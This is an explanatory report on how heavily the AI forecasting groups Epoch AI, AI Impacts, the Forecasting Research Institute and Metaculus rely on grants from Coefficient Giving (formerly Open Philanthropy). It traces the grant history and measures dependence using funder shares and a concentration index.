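# Dependence of AI forecasting groups on one philanthropic funder

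## The funder, the four groups and how a grant works

An AI forecasting group is an organisation whose main work, or a distinct program, is to measure how fast artificial intelligence is advancing or to predict what it will be able to do and when. Four well-known ones are Epoch AI, AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Metaculus. Most of the philanthropic money for the first three, and for Metaculus's AI programs, has come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. This report calls it "the funder" under both names.

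Relying on a single funder could affect the groups in three ways. The funder's interests may steer their agendas, so that some questions about AI get years of work and others get none. A group may not survive if the funder changes its mind about supporting it. A group may also hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding, meaning one that counts against the funder's stated beliefs, strategy or reputation. For instance, the funder believes that AI could pose unprecedented risks, so a forecaster whose data pointed to much smaller risks would have to decide whether to contradict its main funder in public.

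### The funder

The money belongs mostly to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and more in donor-advised funds (accounts at a public charity from which a donor can direct gifts later). They intend to give nearly all of it away within their lifetimes.

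Good Ventures has no staff. Instead of hiring their own, Tuna and Moskovitz joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a separate research and grantmaking project that other donors could one day use too. Tuna explained this choice in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre that studies philanthropy. The project became Open Philanthropy, an independent organisation from June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

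This history explains why the funder's announcements say that it "recommended" a grant rather than "made" one. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that the staff who investigate and recommend grants work at Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that awards no grants itself. Each grant comes from a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, a social welfare organisation called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a donor-advised fund, or Good Ventures. A group's accounts can therefore list several donors when a single team decided on all the grants.

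Recommending grants and paying for them are closely linked in practice. Tuna chairs the LLC's four-member board, and Moskovitz holds another seat. But Tuna told Stanford PACS that for years she did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI safety, and that she relied on the judgment of the people closest to the work. If grants are decided this way, a forecasting group's application depends day to day on a few grantmakers, whom the couple can overrule.

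The couple has also had financial ties to the companies whose systems these groups measure. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but they own no stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million late that year, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that the move was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

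Until the renaming, the funder sorted its grants into focus areas, which it chose by three criteria: how many people or animals a problem affects and how badly, how little other philanthropic money it attracts, and how much difference more money would make. Forecasting became its own focus area in 2024, although the funder had made forecasting grants since 2015. The funder listed it under global catastrophic risks, next to biosecurity and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Money for AI forecasting could come from either the forecasting or the AI risk budget, and Metaculus received grants from both.

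In November 2025 the focus areas became funds that outside donors can join. Each fund now has its own page, with its own featured grants and a list of the donors who agree to be named, in place of one central database of grants. (The Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though Coefficient Giving continues what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.)

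The new name brought some change in whose money the funder directs, but less than the word "multidonor" suggests. By Tuna's count, the funder directed over $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz in 2025, while the couple gave more than $600 million in their 2025 fiscal year, according to Forbes India. Outside money would then be roughly a quarter of the total, though the two counts may not cover the same months. The two pooled funds that Coefficient Giving (2025) presented as models when it announced the change deal with lead poisoning and economic growth, not AI forecasting.

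Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who picks AI safety grants one at a time from opportunities that the funder's staff have vetted. Such a donor gives grantees a second source of money, but one that relies on advice from the same staff.

### The four groups

**Epoch AI** started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. After a 2022 paper on how much computing power AI developers use for training, seven of them set up an organisation. They said in *Announcing Epoch* that it would work out when and how AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might arrive. Epoch had close ties to the funder from the start. The announcement named Open Philanthropy as a collaborator and Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher, as an adviser. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was at first Epoch's fiscal sponsor, which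 means it lent Epoch its legal status and handled its money. Epoch is now its own tax-exempt nonprofit. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch takes no position on AI policy.

**AI Impacts** works on what Open Philanthropy called "strategic questions" about advanced AI and the risks it may bring. Its main forecasting product is a survey of experts on AI progress. The survey collects opinions, whereas Epoch works mostly with data on hardware, models and test scores. A survey can cover things that databases don't, such as specialists' fears, but the accuracy of its forecasts depends on the respondents' foresight.

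**FRI** was founded in 2022 and, like Epoch, is a US tax-exempt charity. Its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research showed that selecting people with good records, training them and combining their answers improves forecasts. The people with the best records are called "superforecasters". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, it asks panels of superforecasters and subject experts the same long-range questions about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. It also runs adversarial collaborations on the future of AI, in which people who disagree try to work out together why they disagree. FRI started small, with three employees in 2023 according to Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a profile drawn from tax data, though it also uses contractors.

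**Metaculus** is the only company among the four groups, and the oldest of those whose founding date is easy to establish. The astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The movement, whose ideas Tuna and Moskovitz share, tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others. Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to stated public purposes, which in its case include widening public access to forecasts. Anyone can register a prediction on its website, which combines the predictions into a running community forecast and scores them once the outcome is known. One count on the site listed 1.9 million predictions on about 10,000 questions,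 which cover far more than AI. Metaculus is an AI forecasting group because it runs a distinct program of AI questions and tournaments, in which forecasters compete on a fixed set of questions.

### Kinds of grant

The funder's staff first investigate a grant opportunity. They often write down probabilities for what the grant will achieve so that they can check their judgment later. If they recommend the grant, one of the paying entities awards it, and the staff handle the transfer and later evaluate the results. The type of award determines how the recipient may use the money.

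*General support* is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy recommended $620,000 in general support to AI Impacts over two years. The group could hire, pay rent or change its research plan without asking Open Philanthropy for permission.

A *project grant* pays for a specific piece of work, and the donor agrees to the topic in advance, regardless of who proposed it. For example, Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a $2.74 million grant that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in March 2026 for a public tracker of AI data centres.

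Under a *contract*, the funder buys a service. Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for a forecasting tournament on the future of machine learning. The funder was in effect a customer and could specify what it wanted.

A *prize* rewards an applicant for doing better than others. The closest example in the funder's record is its 2022 Regranting Challenge, which was outside forecasting. It awarded $150 million to other grantmakers, including the Gates Foundation, to give away in areas they knew better. Coefficient Giving said it partly intended to get more money to the most effective funders. The winners still had to spend the prize money on grants in the chosen areas.

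A *renewal* is a new award that follows an earlier one for the same or similar work. A typical example is Open Philanthropy's $2.75 million grant *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, which followed support for the same purpose a year earlier.

A group's freedom depends on what else it could have done with a grant, and the labels "project" and "general support" only partly show that. The Metaculus platform grants are labelled as project grants, but improving the platform is a large part of what Metaculus does, so they probably work much like general support. Epoch lists the data-centre tracker and a $600,000 computing budget under "General Support", although both have specific purposes.

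A grant's duration matters as well as its type. FRI took in about $235,000 in 2023 and spent about $1.4 million, but it also held $4.2 million in assets, so the shortfall did not necessarily mean it was in trouble. Multi-year funding probably explains the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes two grants worth $6.3 million over three years, and such grants can enter the accounts all at once and be spent over several years. A group funded this way is quite secure in the middle of a grant and much less so near the end, when the funder decides whether to renew it.

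### Why philanthropy pays for forecasts

A published forecast is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and once it is online, nobody can stop people who did not pay from using it.

Coefficient Giving uses the free-rider problem to argue that donors should pay for early-stage research in general. Suppose a database of AI training runs costs $1 million a year to maintain and is worth $20,000 a year to each of 200 ministries, investment firms and newsrooms. Together they value it at $4 million a year, but none would pay the full million alone, and each can read it for free if the others pay. So each waits, and nobody funds it. Coefficient Giving adds that AI companies earn quick rewards for making systems more capable, while the risks are uncertain and fall largely on other people. Governments are the usual answer to free riding, but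 in the funder's view even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit from research it pays for.

One way around the problem is to sell private forecasts. Epoch's clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profit mainly on its public research. Some paid work also produces public data. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes a study of biological AI models for Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological risks, which received a short private report while the data was made public. But a forecast that stays private doesn't help legislators or journalists, and Epoch says it exists because most information about AI would otherwise stay with the few people who build it.

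Some of the customers with the most reason to pay are also the companies being measured. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and in mid-2025 it was the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch concedes that this lowered confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Commercial income brings its own conflicts of interest, and a donor with nothing to sell can seem to bring fewer.

The funder also reads the forecasts, so it is not entirely disinterested. It said of the 2024 Metaculus grant that better forecasts would help in fields relevant to its work, including AI. Its spending on AI risk depends partly on how soon it expects dangerous systems, so it has practical reasons to want forecasts on some questions more than others.

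The public-good argument explains why somebody other than customers has to pay for most published forecasting, but not why it is nearly always the same donor. That could happen because donors can free-ride too. Once one large foundation has covered a group's budget, the others have good reason to spend their money elsewhere.

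## How one funder came to pay for most of this work

The funder first wanted AI forecasts to guide its own decisions. In 2015 it was still working out how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI, which depended partly on how soon such systems might exist. Few people studied that question full time, so the funder's staff began studying it themselves. The funder then made small grants to outsiders, and from 2022 it paid for a large share of some organisations' overall budgets.

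### The funder's own need for AI timelines

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability, usually given as probabilities spread over many years. In October 2015 Luke Muehlhauser, a member of the funder's staff, wrote *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a short study to inform the funder's investigation of AI risk. He did no literature search because he had followed the small field since 2011 and thought he knew where to find most of the best recent work. Much of that work came from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts, and he relied heavily on it. The funder was using AI Impacts' research more than a year before it gave the group any money.

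Muehlhauser's answer to his own question was "Very little." He was 70% confident that a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 10 to 120 years away. His complaints about the evidence anticipated what the funder later paid for. Only one existing survey had used a properly chosen sample of AI scientists, and he wanted someone to repeat it every three or five years, perhaps with the 300 most cited. He also said that individual forecasters almost never explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to find the number they disagreed about.

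In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the organisation that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to a later Open Philanthropy summary, he argued that the chance of it by 2036 was above 10%.

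A large donor has to decide when to give as well as where. Money invested at 5% a year grows to about 2.7 times its original value in twenty years, so waiting allows more grants. But if transformative AI arrives in year fifteen, money meant to make it safe is worth little in year twenty. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was working on a version of this problem in early 2021. She wrote in her *AMA*, an online question session, that she was trying to estimate how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" could buy, meaning the least valuable dollar the funder would still spend for the sake of the distant future. If a current proposal would do less good per dollar than that estimate, the funder should save the money instead.

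Cotra had already written the best known of the in-house forecasts, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a system able to do the hardest and most consequential human work. She then estimated when a company or government could afford that much, given better algorithms, cheaper hardware and growing budgets.

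Suppose the training run needs about 1,000 times more computing power than anyone can afford today, a gap that would take roughly ten halvings to close. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two years, hardware prices halve every four years, and budgets double every four, the gap halves every year and the system is ten years away. If budgets stop growing, the gap shrinks more slowly and the wait becomes more than thirteen years. Cotra's model uses probability distributions instead of single numbers, but it depends on the same trends. Anyone who uses it needs good data on how fast those trends are moving, and Epoch later collected much of that data.

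Cotra published the model as a computer program, which also addressed Muehlhauser's complaint about hidden reasoning. The research group Ought helped her link it to a tool that showed other people's forecasts for each input. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, covered which parts of the model mattered most and how its estimates should affect what people do.

Her colleague Tom Davidson approached the same question in other ways. His *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021), which he wrote to inform the funder's work on AI risk, uses the record of past technologies to estimate when AI might match people at virtually any mental task. It relies little on technical details about AI. In January 2023 he published a report on how long it will take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%. For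 a grantmaker, that interval is the time left to react after the economic effects have become obvious. If it is short, most of the useful spending has to come before those effects are obvious.

The effect of these reports on the funder's budget is hard to judge. Cotra warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect an institutional view, and Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that it had no such view because its staff often disagreed. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* describes $225,000 in prizes that Open Philanthropy awarded in August 2023 for new considerations that could influence its views on timelines and risk. Even so, three of its researchers spent years on these questions, which is good evidence that the funder valued the answers and would pay for more of them.

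### From small grants to paying for organisations

Open Philanthropy's first grants to outside groups were small. AI Impacts received $32,000 in December 2016, $100,000 over two years in a 2018 renewal, and another $50,000 in November 2020. Both later grants went through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit that works on AI risk. Metaculus got its first $100,000 in July 2019. Open Philanthropy also paid Hypermind, a forecasting company, $121,124 to collaborate with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. Muehlhauser investigated that contract for Open Philanthropy. Together, AI Impacts and Metaculus received $282,000 over these four years.

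In 2022 the four groups received $14.1 million, fifty times as much. Metaculus received $5.5 million in May. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, the money would provide better planning tools to "Open Philanthropy, our grantees, and many others". Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a June grant of $1.96 million to Epoch, which was then two months old, and its *AI Impacts — General Support* records another that month of $364,893. In December Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for FRI.

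The simplest explanation for the jump is that there were now groups to fund, since Epoch and FRI did not exist before 2022. Open Philanthropy had helped prepare for FRI by supporting Tetlock's planning work in October 2021. Shorter timelines may also have contributed. By August 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but three of that year's four large awards had already been made, so her published revision cannot have prompted those three.

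Epoch's next grant is an example of how one donor comes to cover a whole budget. In its first year, Epoch had grown to 13 people, equal to nine full-time posts, on the funder's $1.96 million. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* asked donors for $6.07 million over two years, with about $2.64 million for the twelve months from October 2023 and $3.42 million for the following twelve. (These are the figures as revised on 14 February 2023, after some donations and changes to the budget forecast.) In April 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $6,922,565, about 14% more than Epoch had asked for.

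The extra $850,000 may have paid for plans that grew between February and April, or it may have been a reserve. Either way, the advertised gap had closed, so other donors had lost their main reason to give, and Epoch could stop fundraising and get on with its research. A single-funder arrangement could arise without anyone wanting one, because the group asked for what it needed and the first donor able to pay the full amount did so.

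Later renewals mostly funded the same work. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* records a $3 million grant in April 2023, a year before the $2.75 million grant for the same platform. FRI received its second large award in February 2025. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, the award was $10.08 million over three years and covered methods for forecasting existential risk and estimates of those risks.

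Open Philanthropy also made smaller project grants. Its *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* describes a $188,558 grant for the kind of research its own analysts had been doing. Two more grants came from a call for proposals to test AI agents on real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* describes one of $532,400 for contests between language models and people, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* describes one of $100,000 for a joint project with the lab of the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting* also mentions a $60,000 grant to FRI.

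Sources give different dates for one of Epoch's larger grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* dates a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025 as the award date for the same sum. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists the grant under the same title, including the year. The later date is probably right because it comes from the side that made the award, although the two funders' records may well be copies of one entry. It also fits Epoch's budget, which ran to September 2025 and would have needed renewing around then. Epoch's date could be a mistake or the date of an earlier promise.

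If February 2025 is correct, though, Epoch received general support twice within about two months, because it also lists $8.5 million in April 2025. That is unusual, so the $8.5 million may be a total that includes the earlier award. Two grants are the more natural reading, because Epoch lists them as separate contributions and dates them a year apart. Some doubt remains because the evidence for the $8.5 million is Epoch's own list. Epoch's total is $47.8 million if the grants are separate and $43.7 million if the larger one includes the smaller.

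| Group | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | November 2020 | $50,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | June 2022 | $364,893 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | $620,000 | General support, two years | Open Philanthropy |
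| AI Impacts | By March 2024 | $345,000 | Expert survey | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | July 2019 | $100,000 | AI forecasting tournament | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | 2024 | $532,400 | Language models against people | Open Philanthropy |
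| FRI | December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting, three years | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | Research and policy use, three years | Good Ventures |
| FRI | Date not given | $100,000 | Language-model benchmark | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | Date not given | $60,000 | Smaller grant | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
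| Epoch | February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch | February 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support, two years | Good Ventures |
| Epoch | March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements | Epoch AI |
| Epoch | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Epoch AI |
| Epoch | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Data-centre tracker | Epoch AI |
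| Epoch | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget | Epoch AI |
| Epoch | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | Epoch AI |

AI Impacts, whose work the funder used first, has received about $1.5 million in these grants, by far the least of the groups. Metaculus has received $11.9 million and FRI at least $16.5 million. Nearly half of Epoch's money came from a single grant in October 2026.

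### A forecasting program of its own

At first the funder's AI governance team, led by Muehlhauser, handled forecasting grants. In August 2023 Benjamin Tereick, who had worked on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute, joined to take charge of them. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024) announced a separate focus area for forecasting in February 2024. Javier Prieto moved from Muehlhauser's team to join Tereick, giving the new area two full-time employees.

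Their main aim was to improve high-stakes decisions. They looked for projects that would get decision-makers to use forecasts, and for accurate forecasts on questions that could change their decisions. Tereick admitted that they did not yet know which kind of project was most promising and would probably try several. The same two people who funded forecasts for the public also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting and managed forecasting services for its staff.

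By November 2025 the program's page, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million. The count evidently includes grants made before the program began, since Open Philanthropy also classed Metaculus's grants from 2019 to 2023 as forecasting grants. If it also includes FRI's 2022 award, the grants for Metaculus's platform and FRI's two large awards make up about $27.6 million of the total, well over half.

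Epoch stayed outside the program. Its 2022 and 2023 grants came under AI risk, as did the one that Good Ventures dates to 2025. A commenter on Tereick's announcement had expected this, reasoning that Epoch's work was more about AI than forecasting. The division looked administrative at the time, but the Forecasting Fund's closure in March 2026 ended the budget that FRI and Metaculus belonged to and left Epoch's in place.

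### Why no second funder of the same size appeared

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most likely rival to Open Philanthropy as a funder of this work. It was interested in the same questions, and in September 2022 it announced an AI Worldview Prize. Two months later, FTX and the fund both collapsed. Open Philanthropy held a contest with almost the same name the following year, and by then it had no rival of comparable size.

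The concentration began before the collapse. By August 2022, according to the EA Forum, Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy and just over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pool gifts from smaller donors. Epoch had already started with a single large grant. With the collapse in November 2022, the new groups lost their best chance of gaining a second major donor while they were still growing. The Future Fund had the money and the interest to take that role, though whether it would have done so is a guess.

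People close to the funder, the group a second donor would most naturally have come from, disagreed about whether forecasting deserved more money. One reader told Tereick that he had yet to see a robust case for spending charitable funds on it. Another, who had worked on forecasting and competed on Metaculus, thought that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants did much less good per dollar than its AI safety grants, and he found Metaculus underwhelming for what it had cost. A third disagreed, and guessed that research on AI timelines had redirected more altruistic money in recent years than any other kind of research. These are comments on a website, and they prove little about the value of the work.

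Governments have bought advice from Epoch but have not taken on the cost of its public research. Its list of donors who gave $70,000 or more includes no government body or university. Britain's technology department and the EU AI Office paid it for consultations, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for a short study of graphics chips. Epoch works with public bodies partly because they make important decisions about AI, so they have a use for its data, but they can read its public databases for free, as other users do.

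Universities have tended to receive money from the funder rather than pay for this work themselves. Tereick named ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for American security agencies, as one of the forecasting grantees. The funder also paid for FRI's benchmark project with Steinhardt's lab. Academic grants may suit this work badly, because a database of AI models loses its value if nobody updates it, and a grant for a fixed-term research project does not pay for years of updating.

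That leaves private donors, and the most persistent of them has been the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its grants are much smaller than Coefficient Giving's. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI*, a compilation of grant records, links Tallinn's $600,000 gift to Epoch to the fund's 2024 round, and the neighbouring entries for other recipients range from $55,000 to $300,000. Tallinn's gift is the largest for which Epoch AI gives an amount from anyone other than Coefficient Giving. The rest came mostly from individuals, including $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah and $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner for a pilot benchmark. In October 2026 the fund gave Epoch another $451,000, about one-fiftieth of Coefficient Giving's grant that month.

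## What counts as dependence and how to measure it

Epoch's grants are so unequal that it looks dependent on the funder. But "dependent" can mean that most of a group's money comes from one place, that nobody else would replace that money, that the funder is free to stop paying, or that the funder decides what the group does. One of these can be true of a group without the others.

Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, and one foundation pays $1.9 million of it, or 95%. If two other foundations have offered to take over the grant, the group could lose its funder and carry on much as before. If nobody has offered, but the foundation has signed a contract to pay for ten years, the group has no other funder to turn to, but its funding is secure until then. If the grant ends next spring and nobody else will pay, the group is in serious trouble without a renewal. Even then, the foundation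 might renew without caring what the group publishes.

Control, where a group does or avoids something because of what its funder wants, is the hardest of these to observe. Financial accounts can show that a funder has the means to control a group, but not whether it does.

### Resource dependence theory

In 1962, the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A depends on B more if A cares more about what B can provide, and less if A can easily get it elsewhere.

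Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations*, and their approach became known as resource dependence theory. In his lecture notes for education students, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Ozan Jaquette explains the theory's three factors. An organisation is more dependent on an outsider when the outsider's resource is more important, the outsider has more discretion over who gets it, and there are fewer alternatives. Every organisation needs electricity, for instance, but the electric company can't simply refuse to sell it, so a research group doesn't depend on its electricity supplier in the way it depends on a donor, who can refuse to give.

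A resource's importance depends on its size relative to everything else the organisation takes in and on its criticality, meaning how well the organisation could function without it. A small resource can be critical. For example, the funder's $600,000 computing budget for Epoch is little more than 1% of what the funder has given the group, but if that budget pays for running new AI models, Epoch could not do its own tests without replacing the money.

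On these criteria, a group becomes more dependent as its grant nears its end, even if the funder's share of its funding stays the same, because the funder has little discretion over money already paid out and a great deal over a renewal. The shortage of alternatives has changed less, since no second donor of similar size has appeared.

The funder also depends on these groups to some extent, because it uses forecasts in its own decisions. In Emerson's terms, the funder's advantage over Epoch is Epoch's dependence on the funder minus the funder's dependence on Epoch. The funder has employed its own forecasters and can pay several outside groups, so it could continue its work if Epoch closed, though it would lose a valuable source of data. Epoch would lose most of its known donations if the funder left. The funder therefore clearly has the advantage, though a smaller one than Epoch's income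 alone would suggest.

In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Nienhüser (2008) reviewed the research on the theory and judged it well confirmed overall. But he also noted that Pfeffer and Salancik described many ways in which organisations respond to pressure, such as complying, hiding information or finding other suppliers, without working out when an organisation will choose one over another. The theory can therefore help to identify a group that is exposed to pressure, but not to predict whether its researchers will give in.

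Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders influence an organisation mainly through the choice of who runs it. A funder's employee on a group's board would be an obvious channel. FRI's 2023 tax return, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists Tetlock, two successive chief executives and three other directors, the academics Lyle Ungar, Jennifer Lerner and Eva Vivalt. This is mild evidence against formal control of FRI through its board, but it doesn't rule out informal influence over whom the group hires.

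### Funder share and the concentration index

The simplest measure of dependence is the *funder share*, the fraction of a group's income over a stated period that comes from one funder:

$$s_F = \frac{\text{income from the funder}}{\text{income from all sources}}$$

The *concentration index* takes account of how the rest of the income is divided. It is the sum of the squared shares of all funders, and economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

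$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Squaring each funder's share gives large funders extra weight. A group with a single funder has an index of 1, and a group with five equal funders has an index of 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one of five funders pays 80% and the others pay 5% each, the index is 0.65. Dividing 1 by the index gives a rough "effective number" of funders, which is about 1.5 in the last case.

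There is no well-founded level at which the index becomes dangerous. Philadelphia Today's *Mitigating Financial Risk for Nonprofits Through Funding Diversification* (2025) advises nonprofits to worry above roughly 1,800 out of 10,000, or 0.18 on the scale used here. Even with equal shares, a group would need at least six funders to get below that. The threshold probably comes from American competition policy, where regulators use 1,800 to mark a highly concentrated market. Exceeding it is a reasonable prompt to look more closely, but the threshold is not a finding about when charities fail.

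Published figures for other nonprofits are also hard to compare with an index of individual funders. Chikoto, Ling and Neely report in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman-Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* that researchers have calculated the index in different ways, largely depending on what data they had. Some versions use broad types of revenue, such as donations, sales and investment income. By that method, a charity funded entirely by donations scores 1 whether it has one donor or ten thousand.

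The same confusion between funding categories and individual funders affects advice to charities. Bridgespan's *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* found that most such nonprofits rely primarily on one category of funding, and it recommends concentrating on a category instead of spreading widely. That doesn't support relying on one funder, because an organisation that specialises in raising money from foundations can still be funded by ten of them.

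### Epoch's share, and what is missing from it

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, which is enough to work out both measures for its larger gifts. The funder's donations total $47,845,707 and everyone else's total $2,211,000, excluding one gift of unstated size. The funder's share is therefore 47,845,707 ÷ 50,056,707, or 95.6%.

The index is the sum of that share squared (0.9136) and the squares of the other donors' shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next largest donor, has given $646,000, or 1.3%, which adds less than 0.0002. All the other donors together add about 0.0004, for a total of 0.914. Epoch's effective number of funders is 1.09.

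The October 2026 grants are very large and will presumably pay for future work, so figures that include them reflect future dependence more than past dependence. Epoch's list may also count the $4.1 million grant twice. The table shows the figures with and without the October grants, and with and without the possible duplicate.

| Gifts counted | From the funder | From others | Funder share | Concentration index |
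|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed gifts | $47.8 million | $2.2 million | 95.6% | 0.91 |
| Without the possible double count | $43.7 million | $2.2 million | 95.2% | 0.91 |
| Without October 2026 | $25.1 million | $1.8 million | 93.5% | 0.87 |
| Without either | $21.0 million | $1.8 million | 92.3% | 0.85 |

Neither choice makes much difference. Income that Epoch doesn't itemise could matter more.

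Small gifts are the least likely to lower the funder's share of Epoch's funding by much. Reducing it from 95.6% to 90% would take another $3.1 million, or at least 45 gifts, each below the $70,000 threshold. Manifund's *Epoch AI*, the group's account on a crowdfunding site, shows five donations to its general appeal, totaling $5,975. Epoch could have many other small donors, but there is no sign that they gave close to $3.1 million.

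Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems in December 2025, but Epoch does not disclose the amount. It could be large, though a gift of several million dollars seems unlikely for a pilot.

Contracts are the biggest gap. Epoch lists 17 engagements with 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and Bridgewater, but gives no prices. For the funder's share of all income before October 2026 to be 75%, Epoch would have needed about $6.6 million beyond its itemised gifts, or roughly $390,000 per engagement if it all came from contracts. That is possible, particularly if building FrontierMath for OpenAI was expensive, but it is a lot for a group that planned in early 2023 to spend about $6 million over two years.

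Epoch also says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, which could mean anything above half. If contracts and other income brought in almost as much as gifts did, the funder's share before October 2026 would be about 47%. A share that low seems unlikely, but Epoch's published figures don't rule it out. The 95.6% figure reliably measures the funder's share of large disclosed gifts, but not its share of total income.

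The same payment can be classed as either a gift or a contract. Epoch AI's funding page used to list Sentinel Bio's payments for work on biological AI models as a collaboration, but now lists them under donors. Counting this $165,000 as a collaboration again would raise the main funder's share of Epoch's gifts by only 0.3 percentage points, but reclassifying payments could change that share much more for a group with several large commissions.

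Epoch invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. If those stocks rise, the gains count as income and lower the funder's share for the year, even though the funder probably supplied most of the money Epoch invested. Such gains can make a group less dependent by increasing its reserves, but they don't mean it has found another donor.

### How one year's accounts can mislead

The date of a single grant can greatly change a funder's share of a group's gifts in a given year. If Epoch's $4.1 million grant is counted in 2024, the funder gave 98% of Epoch's listed gifts that year, and Sentinel Bio gave the remaining $80,000. Good Ventures dates the grant to February 2025, which would put the funder's 2024 share at zero, even though Epoch was still spending the funder's earlier grants.

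FRI's low income for 2023 has the same problem. About $225,000 of the $235,000 came from contributors whom the tax return doesn't identify, so the funder's share of that year's income could be anywhere from zero to 96%.

The low total fits a multi-year grant recorded up front, as American accounting rules generally require for unconditional grants. FRI spent $1.44 million in 2023 and ended the year with net assets of $4.15 million. Given its income that year, it must have started with about $5.35 million, ignoring changes in the value of its investments. Because FRI was founded only in 2022, most of that very likely came from the funder's $6.3 million award in December 2022.

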